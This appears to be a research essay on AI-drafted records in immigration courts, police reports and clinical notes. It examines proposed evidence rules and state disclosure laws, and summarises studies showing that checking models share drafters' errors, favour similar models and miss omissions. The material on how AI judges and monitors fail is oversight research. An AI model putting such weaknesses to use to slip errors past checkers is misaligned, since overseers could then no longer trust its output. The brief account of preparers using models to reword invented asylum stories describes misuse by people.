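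Later courts have enforced the steps unevenly. In *Di Wang v. Merrick Garland* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, treated them as mandatory and sent the case back. In *Singh v. Garland* (2021), the Fifth Circuit had "misgivings" about an immigration judge's use of statements from other cases but upheld the decision because of his other credibility findings.

Matching documents also do not always justify disbelieving the person who submits them. One applicant was found not credible because he had submitted two identical affidavits from different members of a Bangladeshi party, but the Second Circuit (2023) refused to uphold that finding. A judge can count two such affidavits as one, or give them no weight, without concluding that the applicant lied.

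### Similar events in different words

The Ninth Circuit's *Singh v. Garland* (2024) concerned a different applicant, Jaswinder Singh, a farmer from Punjab. He said members of a rival party had attacked him twice in 2017, the first time while he was hanging posters. The immigration judge thought the account resembled many others from the region. Government lawyers then submitted twenty statements by other Indian applicants, with names, places and dates removed, and a chart marking the elements each statement shared with Singh's, such as "Police refuse complaint" and "Family sends them to USA". The government conceded that the wording was substantially different.

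The judge disbelieved Singh, and the Ninth Circuit reversed. It held that the board's decision applies when language, grammar and structure are so similar that they suggest plagiarism, and that broadly similar events are not enough. Persecution is often systematic, so honest victims will tell similar stories. Nearly every viable asylum claim involves some harm, a government that took part in it or failed to stop it, and a journey to the United States.

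The court was also concerned about how the government had chosen the twenty statements. If its lawyers had read a hundred and set aside eighty that were quite different, the twenty would be weak evidence about Singh. The deletions made matters worse, because he could not explain why his statement resembled those of people he could not identify.

Judge N. Randy Smith dissented, arguing that the majority had read the board's decision too narrowly. The board did allow doubts about a few shared facts if they are unique, and cited two accounts of a beating with electric wires attached to a tennis ball. But a beating with sticks for hanging political posters is hardly unique, so the majority's result seems right even under Smith's broader reading.

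### When one model writes for many applicants

A drafting model could serve as the template, the scrivener and the translator at once. It might also write for thousands of applicants who have never met, whereas the transcriber in the brothers' case probably had a limited number of clients. A judge should therefore draw different inferences from matching words when a model may have drafted the records.

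Suppose a judge starts out 80 percent confident that an account is true, and that half of all invented accounts come from people who sell stories and closely match another statement on file. Honest applicants who write separately match one time in a million, as Vomacka estimated, while those who share a preparer or model match half the time. The last column shows how confident the judge should be after finding a match.

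| Honest applicants who share a preparer or model | Chance that an honest statement matches | Confidence that the account is true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in a million | Less than 0.001% |
| 5% | 2.5% | 17% |
| 80% | 40% | 76% |

In the last row, the match reduces the judge's confidence by only four points. The figures are invented, and a model that writes freely may produce close matches much less often than one with fixed instructions. But the one-in-a-million estimate applies only if honest applicants choose their own words, and it makes a large difference if even a small share of them don't.

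Some matches would still be evidence of copying from a particular text. Language models rarely misspell words, so two statements with the same misspellings probably come from one document. Leftover pronouns and gaps where text was deleted are also signs of copying.

A dishonest preparer can use a model to avoid matching words. Someone who sells the same invented story to twenty people can ask for twenty differently worded versions, much as a clinician can have an old note reworded before a billing audit. Under the Ninth Circuit's decision, a judge could not disbelieve the buyers simply because the events in their stories were similar. A test based on wording could therefore catch honest applicants who used the same software and miss dishonest ones who used it to vary their wording.

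Shared drafting also makes agreement about the events weaker evidence that the account is true. Singh submitted statements from his father, a neighbour, local leaders and witnesses to the attack. Suppose instead that a helper gives an applicant's account to a model and asks it to draft letters for four witnesses to sign. If the applicant has the date wrong, all four letters will have the same wrong date.

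Suppose the judge is 50 percent confident of the date before reading the letters. Four independent witnesses, each nine times as likely to give that date if it is right as if it is wrong, would raise the judge's confidence to more than 99.9 percent. The drafted letters support the date only to the extent that the witnesses would have corrected a false one. If each would have done so one time in five, each signature has a likelihood ratio of 1.25 and the four together have a ratio of 1.25⁴, or about 2.4. The judge's confidence should then rise only to 71 percent.

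A model can also make strangers' statements agree. If many accounts of police abuse include a demand to sign a blank page, a model might add that detail to the statement of a man whom police never asked to sign anything. An immigration judge could take the repeated detail as a sign of fabrication, since the board's decision treats unnecessary details that appear in two statements as especially suspicious. A researcher who found the detail in fifty statements could make the opposite mistake and report the demand as a common police practice.

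The board's second step would still protect an honest applicant if he kept what he typed into the model and the draft it produced. At least until the developer retires the model, he could also run it on somebody else's account to see whether the same phrases appear. The brothers' transcriber could not be tested this way.

### Use-of-force reports and video

In *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* (Northern District of Illinois, 2025), protesters, journalists and clergy sued over immigration agents' use of tear gas, pepper balls and other weapons in Chicago. Judge Sara Ellis compared the agents' reports with their body-camera video and found the government's evidence "simply not credible". Her opinion was the first prominent federal one to criticise AI-drafted records.

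For example, one agent reported that protesters on September 26, 2025, were "becoming increasingly hostile". Video showed them simply standing at least thirty feet away when agents first used force. According to a report about another evening, the crowd had thrown dangerous objects without provocation, but video showed that the agents fired first. In a third incident, agents wrote that a cyclist had thrown a bicycle at them. Video showed that the agents had taken a protester's bicycle and thrown it aside.

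Ellis mentioned ChatGPT only in a two-sentence footnote to her 233-page opinion. She had seen body-camera video in which an agent gave ChatGPT a brief sentence and asked it to compile a narrative for a report, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). In the footnote, quoted by Above the Law, she wrote that to the extent agents did this, it "further undermines their credibility and may explain the inaccuracy of these reports".

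Her wording is conditional, and the video would have discredited the reports no matter who had drafted them. Still, her concern is reasonable, because a model given only a sentence must fill the rest of a report with what usually happens in such incidents. If several agents use it, their reports may agree on details that none of them supplied.

The opinion has little force as precedent. In March 2026, after the underlying lawsuit had ended, an appeals court threw out Ellis's injunction, calling it "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect", according to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026). Those criticisms concern the injunction's scope, not how Ellis read the reports.

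Ellis objected that the reports were wrong, while the Arizona court commissioner objected only that he could not tell whose account he was reading.

### Where proposed Rule 707 stands

Federal rule-makers have been working on AI evidence for three years, but their main proposal would not affect most signed reports. Rule 702 already requires a judge to check that an expert's testimony rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. Proposed Rule 707 would extend those checks to AI output that a party offers without an expert, such as when a witness runs a facial recognition program without knowing how it works.

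The public could comment on the proposal from August 2025 to February 2026. Many commenters thought its original term, "machine-generated", was too broad. Some saw no problem that needed a rule yet. But the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. In May, the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the text to cover "artificial intelligence" and to require notice to the other side. A party would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced its output reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests.

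The committee did not send the new version out for comment. Its parent committee agreed in June to leave the rule for further study, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The advisory committee then scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed at all, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are now slowly moving toward shelving the AI project. Even in May, the rule could not have taken effect for more than three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

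If judges adopted the rule, it would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. "The driver reached under the seat" is ordinary eyewitness testimony, so the rule would not cover that sentence in a police report even if a model wrote it. But a diagnosis is an expert opinion. Suppose an AI scribe adds a diagnosis of enlarged prostate to a patient's note, the doctor signs it, and a party offers the note as evidence without calling her as a witness. The draft rule might cover that diagnosis, but the party could reply that it became the doctor's own opinion when she signed. The draft rule has no provision for text that a person edits and signs.

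AI-drafted reports may also be missing from the evidence about whether courts need a rule. One witness searched the case law up to January 2026 and found no attempt to offer a generative model's conclusions without an expert (U.S. Courts, 2026). But that search would probably miss a draft signed by an officer or a doctor, because it reaches court as that person's work.

Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, instead proposes expanding the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI (abstract in Solum, 2026, *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*). Unless an exception applied, a witness could then not repeat what ChatGPT concluded, just as a witness cannot repeat what a neighbour concluded. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules thinks hearsay law is a poor fit because nobody can cross-examine an AI system. That objection is not decisive, since courts already admit statements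 by people whom nobody cross-examines under the exceptions for routine records.

Bellin's approach might cover signed reports that Rule 707 would not. When one person's statement contains another's, each needs its own hearsay exception, so the police officer's writing down a bystander's words in *Johnson v. Lutz* did not make them admissible. If a model's sentence in an officer's report counted as a second statement, the prosecution would have to justify admitting it separately. The court would first need to know which sentences the model had written, and a signed report seldom includes that information.

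## AI models that check records written by AI models

Nobody can read every note that a hospital's AI scribes draft in a day, so companies often use a language model to check them. A checking model, which researchers usually call a judge, is an AI model that reads records to grade, audit or monitor them. For a medical note, it typically receives the transcript of the visit and the draft, and flags whatever looks wrong. It costs far less than a clinician and can read every note. But its developers may have trained it on much the same text as the drafting model, and it may even be the same model.

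### How a checker passes the drafter's mistakes

Suppose a doctor asks about chest pain, the patient talks about her knee instead, and the AI draft records that she denies chest pain. A second model that checks the draft against the transcript will miss the error if it also tends to treat a missing answer as a no. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes this risk for models from the same family. A GPT-based judge may give high scores to GPT-written clinical text because neither model can reliably recognise the errors in it.

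The damage depends on how strongly the two models' errors are correlated. Say that each is wrong about 10 percent of statements and that the correlation between their errors is r. When the drafter is wrong, the chance that the checker is wrong too is

0.1 + 0.9r.

| Correlation between the models' errors | Share of the drafter's errors that the checker catches |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.25 | 68% |
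| 0.5 | 45% |
| 1 | 0% |

A company that tested the checker on randomly planted mistakes would measure a 90 percent catch rate in every row, and might not notice that the checker catches only half as many of the mistakes the company's own drafting model makes.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 publicly downloadable models in pairs on true and false statements, such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.25, and both models accepted 13.3 percent of the false statements. In the worst case, 37 percent of the statements that both accepted were false. Pairing models from different families made little difference. Gorbett and colleagues also warn that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written, as a checking model does.

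Asking two models about a statement and its opposite can prove some shared errors without an answer key. If both models accept both statements, both have accepted the false one. This method exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the models' shared errors. It cannot detect an error when a model accepts the false statement and rejects the true one, because the model hasn't contradicted itself.

Some shared errors come from gaps in the training data. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) distinguishes these from errors that depend on chance in a training run. Training again on the same data can fix chance errors, but fixing errors caused by gaps generally requires new data. For example, if a drug comes up in one visit in a thousand, a training set of a thousand visits has a 37 percent chance of never mentioning it (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Every model trained only on that set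 would then have the same gap.

### Algorithmic monoculture

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, define algorithmic monoculture as a situation "in which many decision-makers all rely on the same algorithm". The name comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a region's harvest if everyone plants the same crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that monoculture can also do harm in ordinary conditions, whereas people had mostly worried about sudden shocks of this kind.

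In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or use a shared algorithmic ranking. If the algorithm is more accurate than the evaluators, each firm may do better with it whatever the other firm does. Yet under certain conditions, both would hire better people on average if both kept their own evaluators. If the shared ranking wrongly places a weak candidate second, the firm that hires second is likely to get her, whereas its own evaluator might have avoided the mistake.

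The hiring result doesn't apply directly to a drafter and a checker, because they don't compete for anything. The value of a fresh ranking does carry over, since a second reading of a record helps most where the first went wrong. Even in hiring, the harm may be modest. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper bound on the loss in one such market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk.

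### Programs that failed together

Engineers had met a similar problem decades earlier. In N-version programming, several people separately write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the majority's output counts as correct. Airbus used two separately written programs in the flap controls of its A310. Some engineers also proposed testing safety software by running two versions and assuming the output was right whenever the versions agreed. These methods depend on the programs failing independently.

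Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had already tested heavily.

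Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed. Their separate failure rates imply that this would have happened on only about 127 inputs if they had failed independently. One program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one from California failed on all of those, although it failed on only 936 of the million. If these two had failed independently, they would probably never have failed on the same input.

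Some of the students made the same mistakes in geometry. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the same case. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are hard for everyone. They also suggest that testing may remove the unusual mistakes and leave the common ones. This could happen to language models too, since developers test them extensively before release.

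The experiment used students and one fairly small program. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming might be less reliable than the theory predicted, not that it was useless. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people are experimenting with many versions again because language models have made programs cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, the programs may have even more in common than the students' programs did.

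### How often models give the same wrong answer

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for shared errors on two public leaderboards, which rank models by their answers to multiple-choice questions. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. The table shows the calculation for five invented questions.

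| Correct answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | How the question counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | A | Not at all, since both are right |
| B | B | C | Not at all, since one is right |
| C | D | D | Both wrong, same answer |
| A | C | B | Both wrong, different answers |
| D | B | B | Both wrong, same answer |

The models match on two of the three questions that count, or 67 percent. Leaving out the other questions matters because two accurate models agree most of the time just because both are right.

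On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, which had 71 models and 14,042 questions, pairs of models gave the same wrong answer on 60 percent of the questions that both got wrong. Random choices among the three wrong options would have matched 33 percent of the time. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, which had 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, pairs matched 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Two students who had never met would probably also match more often than chance, because many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the rest.

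More accurate models matched more often, even when different companies had made them. Kim and colleagues' regression on the Helm data predicts a match rate of 60 percent for two models of average accuracy and 74 percent for two that are each one standard deviation above average. Having the same developer adds only about 2 percentage points. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of the increase with accuracy. When the key is wrong, two models that are both right appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger share of the apparent errors as models improve.

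Kim and colleagues then used one model as a judge, with its answers as the key for grading the others. Suppose the judge answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and, when it and another model both get a question wrong, they give the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60 | 90 |
| Correct answers that the judge also gives | 55 | 77 |
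| Wrong answers that the judge also gives | 9 | 4 |
| Score from the judge | 64 | 81 |

The weaker model gets credit for nine wrong answers and loses credit for five right ones. If its wrong answers had matched the judge's only a third of the time, it would have gained credit for five wrong answers and lost credit for five right ones, and its score would have been correct. The stronger model loses credit for 13 right answers to questions that the judge got wrong. On Helm, every judge inflated the scores of less accurate models in this way, especially those from its own developer, and gave more accurate models too little credit. A hospital that used such a judge to grade AI scribes could easily underestimate how much better a new scribe was.

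The problem is smaller when the judge is much more capable than the model it checks. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), models revised responses with and without a user's feedback, and a judge had to pick the better version. When the small model Qwen3-8B wrote both versions, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly picked the one with feedback 80.8 percent of the time, compared with 67.6 percent when Qwen3-8B judged its own work. When the stronger Gemini 3 Flash wrote them, Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct only 54.6 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. A company that already drafts with one of the best models cannot use a much more capable one as the judge.

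### Judges that favour similar models

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, asked whether judges are more generous to models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity adjusts for the agreement that two models would reach by chance, given their accuracy:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

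If two models are each right 80 percent of the time on questions with four options, they should by chance both be right on 64 percent and give the same wrong answer on another 1.3 percent (0.2 × 0.2/3). If they actually agree on 75 percent, their similarity is (0.75 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.28. A similarity of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 is the maximum. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, so a confident answer counts for more than a near-tie.

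Nine AI judges then graded free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, marking each answer right or wrong without seeing the correct one. The judges' scores had an average correlation of 0.84 with the similarity between judge and model. Part of this correlation arose because accurate models tend to resemble a capable judge, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. For example, the judge Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 percent of answers correct for its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent for Llama-3.1-70B. In the multiple-choice version, which was scored against known answers, the smaller Qwen model got 41 percent right and the Llama model 51 percent.

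Goel and colleagues note that this correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, offer a possible explanation. They compared different judges' ratings of answers from the same model family and found that judges from that family favoured them by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Much of this preference correlated with how predictable the text was to the judge. These judges were also inconsistent, since more than half of the paired comparisons changed when the two answers swapped places.

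Newer models show the same favouritism when they judge medical answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model had written each one. Bias was measured as the number of places higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven did on average. All eight favoured their own answers, by 1.22 places on average. When the models played doctors in simulated consultations, the bias was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

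Hiding the names doesn't solve the problem, and revealing them reduced the bias slightly, by about 0.09 places. The measure doesn't show that a model was wrong about its own answer, since the other seven models may have undervalued it. But a company that uses the same model to both draft and grade notes should expect better grades than another model would give.

### Whether the errors are really shared

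In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) found that systems with a common origin don't always fail the same people. They divided the rate at which every system failed the same person by the rate expected if failures were independent. Sharing training data reliably raised this ratio. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt to many tasks, raised it only sometimes. The same ratio was almost fifty for the five AI scribes that all got the same facts wrong.

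Systems had more failures in common when developers left the shared model unchanged and trained only a simple final layer than when they retrained the whole model. Some scribe vendors may do even less and only write their own instructions for a common model, so the more reassuring results from full retraining may not apply to their products. The experiments also used much older and smaller models than those that draft records today.

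In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) question how researchers measure shared errors. Garg and Raghavan had helped make the case for concern, Garg in the leaderboard study and Raghavan in the hiring model. The three reanalysed the leaderboard data with a method from educational testing that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty, then counts only the agreement that these estimates cannot explain. Much of the correlation between models disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative.

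But the method estimates which questions are hard from the models' own answers. If every model in the data has the same gap in its knowledge, questions about it just look hard. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but a correlation among them emerged as the researchers added other companies' models. Jo and colleagues cannot tell whether the Helm models make independent errors or are so alike that the method hides their similarity. They also prove that a flexible enough account of question difficulty can explain any pattern of agreement among models.

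Hossain and colleagues made a similar adjustment for newer models, using mistakes by weaker models to estimate how hard each comparison was. The adjustment barely changed the average correlation between the leading judges on a general test (from 0.465 to 0.467) and lowered it from 0.42 to 0.38 on a safety test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 made the same error together 7.7 times as often as they would by chance, so their three verdicts were equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones. Difficulty for weak models evidently explains little of this overlap. However, the adjustment would miss comparisons that are hard only for strong models, which is the problem Jo and colleagues describe.

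Some apparent errors may also come from the people who supplied the answers treated as correct. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that language models and a different kind of automated judge were wrong in the same places. It lists unstated grading conventions and disagreement between human raters among the possible reasons.

### Whether AI errors pass into people's judgments

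Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, looked for AI errors in human forecasts on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro made forecasts for 568 questions whose outcomes were already known, and their errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro concludes that the three models are in effect one oracle with some noise. The figure overstates the problem, because it counts ordinary uncertainty as error. If two forecasters correctly gave every event a 70 percent chance, their measured errors would have a correlation of 1.

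Spiro then examined 179 questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. People's forecasts moved slightly toward what the models would later predict, but they also moved toward what actually happened, and after accounting for that Spiro found no significant influence from the models. The test had only a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated, so it doesn't rule one out. It also compared forecasts from before November 2022 with the first ones after January 2023, when perhaps few people were using ChatGPT to forecast.

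Metaculus forecasters were much more accurate than the models and wrote their own predictions. A clinician with an AI scribe instead starts from the model's text, so the model's errors can enter the record far more directly. Spiro also found that people's errors before ChatGPT had much the same pattern across topics as the models' errors, perhaps because the models had learned from human writing. The comparison covers only five topics, but if the pattern holds more widely, a human reviewer who never saw the draft could still share some of its mistakes.

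### From multiple choice to medical notes

The 60 percent figure from Helm is little help in estimating how often two notes will contain the same error. A note can be wrong in far more than three ways, which makes it less likely that two false statements will match. But a fact can be left out in only one way, so if a drafter omits a fact and a checker overlooks it, their errors match exactly. Goel and colleagues limited their similarity measure to multiple-choice questions because researchers had no precise way to score free text.

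In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI judges could detect errors in notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 202 pairs, the flawed note had an added or altered fact, and in 298 it lacked a fact that the transcript contained. They measured how often a judge gave the flawed note a lower score than the correct one, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight versions of the judge, this rate was between 0.79 and 0.94 for added or altered facts but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions. When the judges saw one note at a time, as they would in practice, none reliably flagged notes with omissions more often than notes without errors.

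In Fox and colleagues' experiment, AI checkers were worst at catching omissions. This is a serious weakness, because most of the errors in AI scribes' notes are omissions. The experiment doesn't show that drafters and checkers struggle with the same individual facts, because Fox and colleagues removed the facts deliberately. People may not have the same weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors.

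A judge can check a false statement against the transcript, but when a note omits something, there is no statement to check. Rewording the question and taking several votes did not help much. Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One version flagged only 36.9 percent of the flawed notes, and it also flagged 6.2 percent of the correct ones. Fox works for Composo, which sells AI evaluation, and so has an interest in showing that ordinary judges fall short.

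Better models alone may not fix this. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the strongest general judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came last at spotting omissions, and the weakest, GPT-4o-mini, tied for first. The comparison used only 50 items, and the judges scored within 10 points of one another, so the ranking could easily change.

A checker also needs the sources behind the record. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes an AI assistant that made an error when answering a question from three passages. The judge flagged the answer only after it was also given the passages. If a hospital has deleted the recording and transcript of a visit, a checking model can assess only whether the note is plausible, and language models are good at writing plausible notes.

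In a related audit, Fox and colleagues found at least one confirmed failure in 31.3 percent of 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes. Two of the scribes described physical examinations in notes on telephone calls, presenting what patients said about their history as if the doctor had observed it. A checker that sees only the note might well accept such an examination as genuine.

### Detail that later software cannot recover

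Other software reads notes to predict which patients will get worse or to choose billing codes. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs*, Liu, Soni and Nguyen (2026) tested how well such software works after a language model has rewritten the notes. They had three small models rephrase 4.6 million hospital notes. Then they trained one set of prediction programs on the originals and another on the rephrased versions, and tested each set on the kind of notes it was trained on.

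The two sets did about equally well on three broad tasks: predicting whether a patient would die in hospital, whether the patient would return within 30 days, and which payment group the stay belonged to. On the fourth task, choosing from about 8,000 diagnosis and procedure codes, rephrasing lowered the programs' score by 4 to 10 percent. The score, called micro F1, falls when a program assigns wrong codes or misses right ones.

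Liu and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 to break a sample of the notes into single facts and compare those facts to find out what had gone missing.

| Model and notes | New note's facts that the original supports | Original facts that survive |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, all sampled notes | 90% | 59% |
| Llama, notes over 2,000 words | 90% | 31% |
| Llama, long notes rewritten in short chunks | 87% | 79% |
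| Mistral, all sampled notes | 97% | 81% |
| Mistral, notes over 2,000 words | 96% | 72% |
| Mistral, long notes rewritten in short chunks | 94% | 78% |

Llama's versions of long notes would pass a check of each statement against the original, which supported 90 percent of them, but they left out more than two-thirds of the original facts. An overseer who tested the notes by predicting deaths or readmissions might not notice the omissions either, because a few prominent facts may be enough for those predictions. Someone auditing a bill often needs the missing details. Rewriting the notes in chunks of about 150 words kept more details but also introduced more unsupported statements, probably because the model could not see the rest of the note.

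The models were small, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the most capable models would probably lose less. Liu and colleagues found similar results with a few other models but did not test the leading ones. They also relied on a single AI model to compare the facts, and no clinician repeated the comparison. The drop in coding scores is stronger evidence because it does not depend on that model's judgment.

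Records are often rewritten more than once, for instance when one model drafts a visit note and another later summarises it for a referral. Liu and colleagues simulated this by having a model rephrase its own output five times. Predictions of readmission stayed about as accurate, but the choice of billing codes gradually worsened.

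## Ways to keep independent evidence in the record

Once a fact is missing from a note, no software can recover it from the note alone. Overseers need other records kept with the note, such as the AI draft, the recording, or an account that the signer wrote first. Some measures add a separate observation of the event, others let a reader trace a sentence to its source, and some only disclose the use of AI.

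Even a notice that records share AI drafting helps an auditor judge how far to trust them. In the earlier example of a nurse's dose, an auditor who mistook two half-copied records for independent ones would be 90 percent confident when she should be 63 percent confident. A notice lets her correct that figure, but it can't supply the independent evidence she would need to be 90 percent confident.

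### What Draft One kept

In 2025, EFF used public records and Axon's manuals to investigate what Draft One, Axon's report-writing software, kept after an officer finished a report. The software saved neither the first draft nor any later version. Its logs recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which sentences the software had written. If an officer generated several drafts of one incident, nobody could check whether the model had interpreted the audio differently each time.

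Some departments could at least find their AI-drafted reports. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office, which requires a disclosure in the report text, searched for the words "draft one" and found more than 3,000 reports from about four months. Police in Frederick, Colorado, could not search this way, and an Axon representative first told them that no filter existed. The company, which tracked the reports internally, then exported the list for them.

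An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company deliberately did not store drafts, since "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. A colleague compared Draft One to a word processor, where nobody expects an officer to save every version. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, while Axon and the officer both contribute to an AI-assisted one. EFF's argument is better, because without the AI draft a reader can't tell whether the officer wrote a sentence or just left it in.

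Comparing drafts with finished reports is feasible, because Axon has done it for its own purposes. In June 2025, Axon (2025) described a programme that compares the two and stores the results. In another programme, Axon uses pairs of drafts and reports to work out a department's style rules, then deletes its copies of the pairs within six hours. A police chief could use the first programme to see how much officers change the drafts. The second may make AI sentences look more like officers' own, so readers would depend even more on a saved draft to tell them apart.

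### What California and Utah require

California's SB 524 took effect on January 1, 2026. Under Penal Code section 13663, police who write a report partly or fully with AI must state in the report that they used AI and name the program. The officer must sign the report to verify that its facts are true. The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report, along with a log of who used the AI and which footage it drew on.

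A first draft is most useful next to the recording, because a reader can then look for each statement in three places.

| On the recording | In the first draft | In the signed report | Where the statement probably came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Somebody's words at the scene, which the officer left in |
| No | No | Yes | The officer, after reading the draft |
| No | Yes | Yes | The officer's notes before drafting, or the model's invention |
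| Yes | Yes | No | Somebody's words at the scene, which the officer took out |

Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) explains that officers can now type or dictate extra details before the software writes the draft, and that the software blends these details into the narrative. Axon logs whether the officer gave any details but does not store the details themselves. If a draft says the driver reached under the seat and nobody says so on the recording, the officer may have added it or the model may have made it up. When California's governor signed the bill, EFF wrote that the first draft would let judges and lawyers readily see which portions the officer wrote. The first draft does help identify what officers add later, but it doesn't separate the details they gave beforehand from text the model generated.

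The law has other gaps. It requires agencies to identify the footage but doesn't itself require them to keep it, so a draft could outlast the only source for checking it. The law's definition of AI refers to tools that draft from camera recordings or dictated reports, so it might not cover an officer who types a sentence into ChatGPT and asks for a narrative, as one immigration agent did in Chicago.

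The section also does not separately require anyone to give the draft to the defence, though other disclosure rules may apply. Lawmakers added a provision by amendment that a draft does not count as the officer's statement, according to the California Legislature's *Law enforcement agencies* (2025). This is fair to an officer who corrected a mistake in the draft. A defence lawyer can still use the draft to ask where a sentence came from. Kevin Little, a defence lawyer in Fresno, called the law a step in the right direction but not a true remedy, according to KVPR (2025).

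EFF had pointed out that Draft One could not comply with SB 524 as long as it discarded its drafts. Axon has since added a setting that keeps them, which it attributes to the new legislation. The setting is off by default and available only in the United States. It saves the unedited AI draft but not the officer's later versions. Another option deletes drafts when the department deletes the footage, and Axon warns departments not to use it if they must keep reports longer than the footage.

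San Diego at first responded by keeping AI out of its police reports. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), an order issued the day before the law took effect, the San Diego Police Department told officers that it had authorised no generative AI program for writing police reports. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use and Prohibitions* (2026) extended this to search warrants and other official documents. But McWhinney (2026) reported in *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* that on July 31 the department asked companies for information about AI report-writing tools, with an estimated contract value of $500,000 to $3 million. The department hopes the tools will free officers to answer calls sooner. The request was for planning only and doesn't commit the city to buying anything.

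Utah requires much less than California. SB 180, *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (Utah Legislature, 2025), took effect on May 7, 2025. If any part of a report is written with generative AI, the report must contain a disclaimer, and its author must certify that they read it for accuracy. Each agency must also have a policy on generative AI, and in 2026 legislators proposed making agencies publish it (Utah Legislature, 2026). Utah's law covers more kinds of software and records than California's, including narratives written with ChatGPT, but it does not require anyone to keep a draft.

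Readers learn from the disclaimer only that AI helped draft the report. The Arizona commissioner who released a driver knew that and still could not tell whose account he was reading. The certification may add evidence, but only to the extent that officers find and remove false statements. Neither law's effect on report accuracy is known. A fair test would compare reports with footage before and after each law took effect, ideally alongside reports from a state without such a law.

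### How long to keep recordings

A saved draft shows what the signer changed, and a recording can show whether the changes were right. But GAO warned that some medical tools may never store the recording, and under a 30-day limit like the one in Hawaii, it would be gone by the time an insurer questions a claim months after the visit.

Hospitals have good reasons to delete recordings of visits. A recording contains far more than the note, including the patient's voice, remarks about relatives and things the doctor rightly judged irrelevant, so a thief would learn more from a year of recordings than from a year of notes. Patients who know that the hospital will keep every word may also be less frank about drugs, sex or violence at home.

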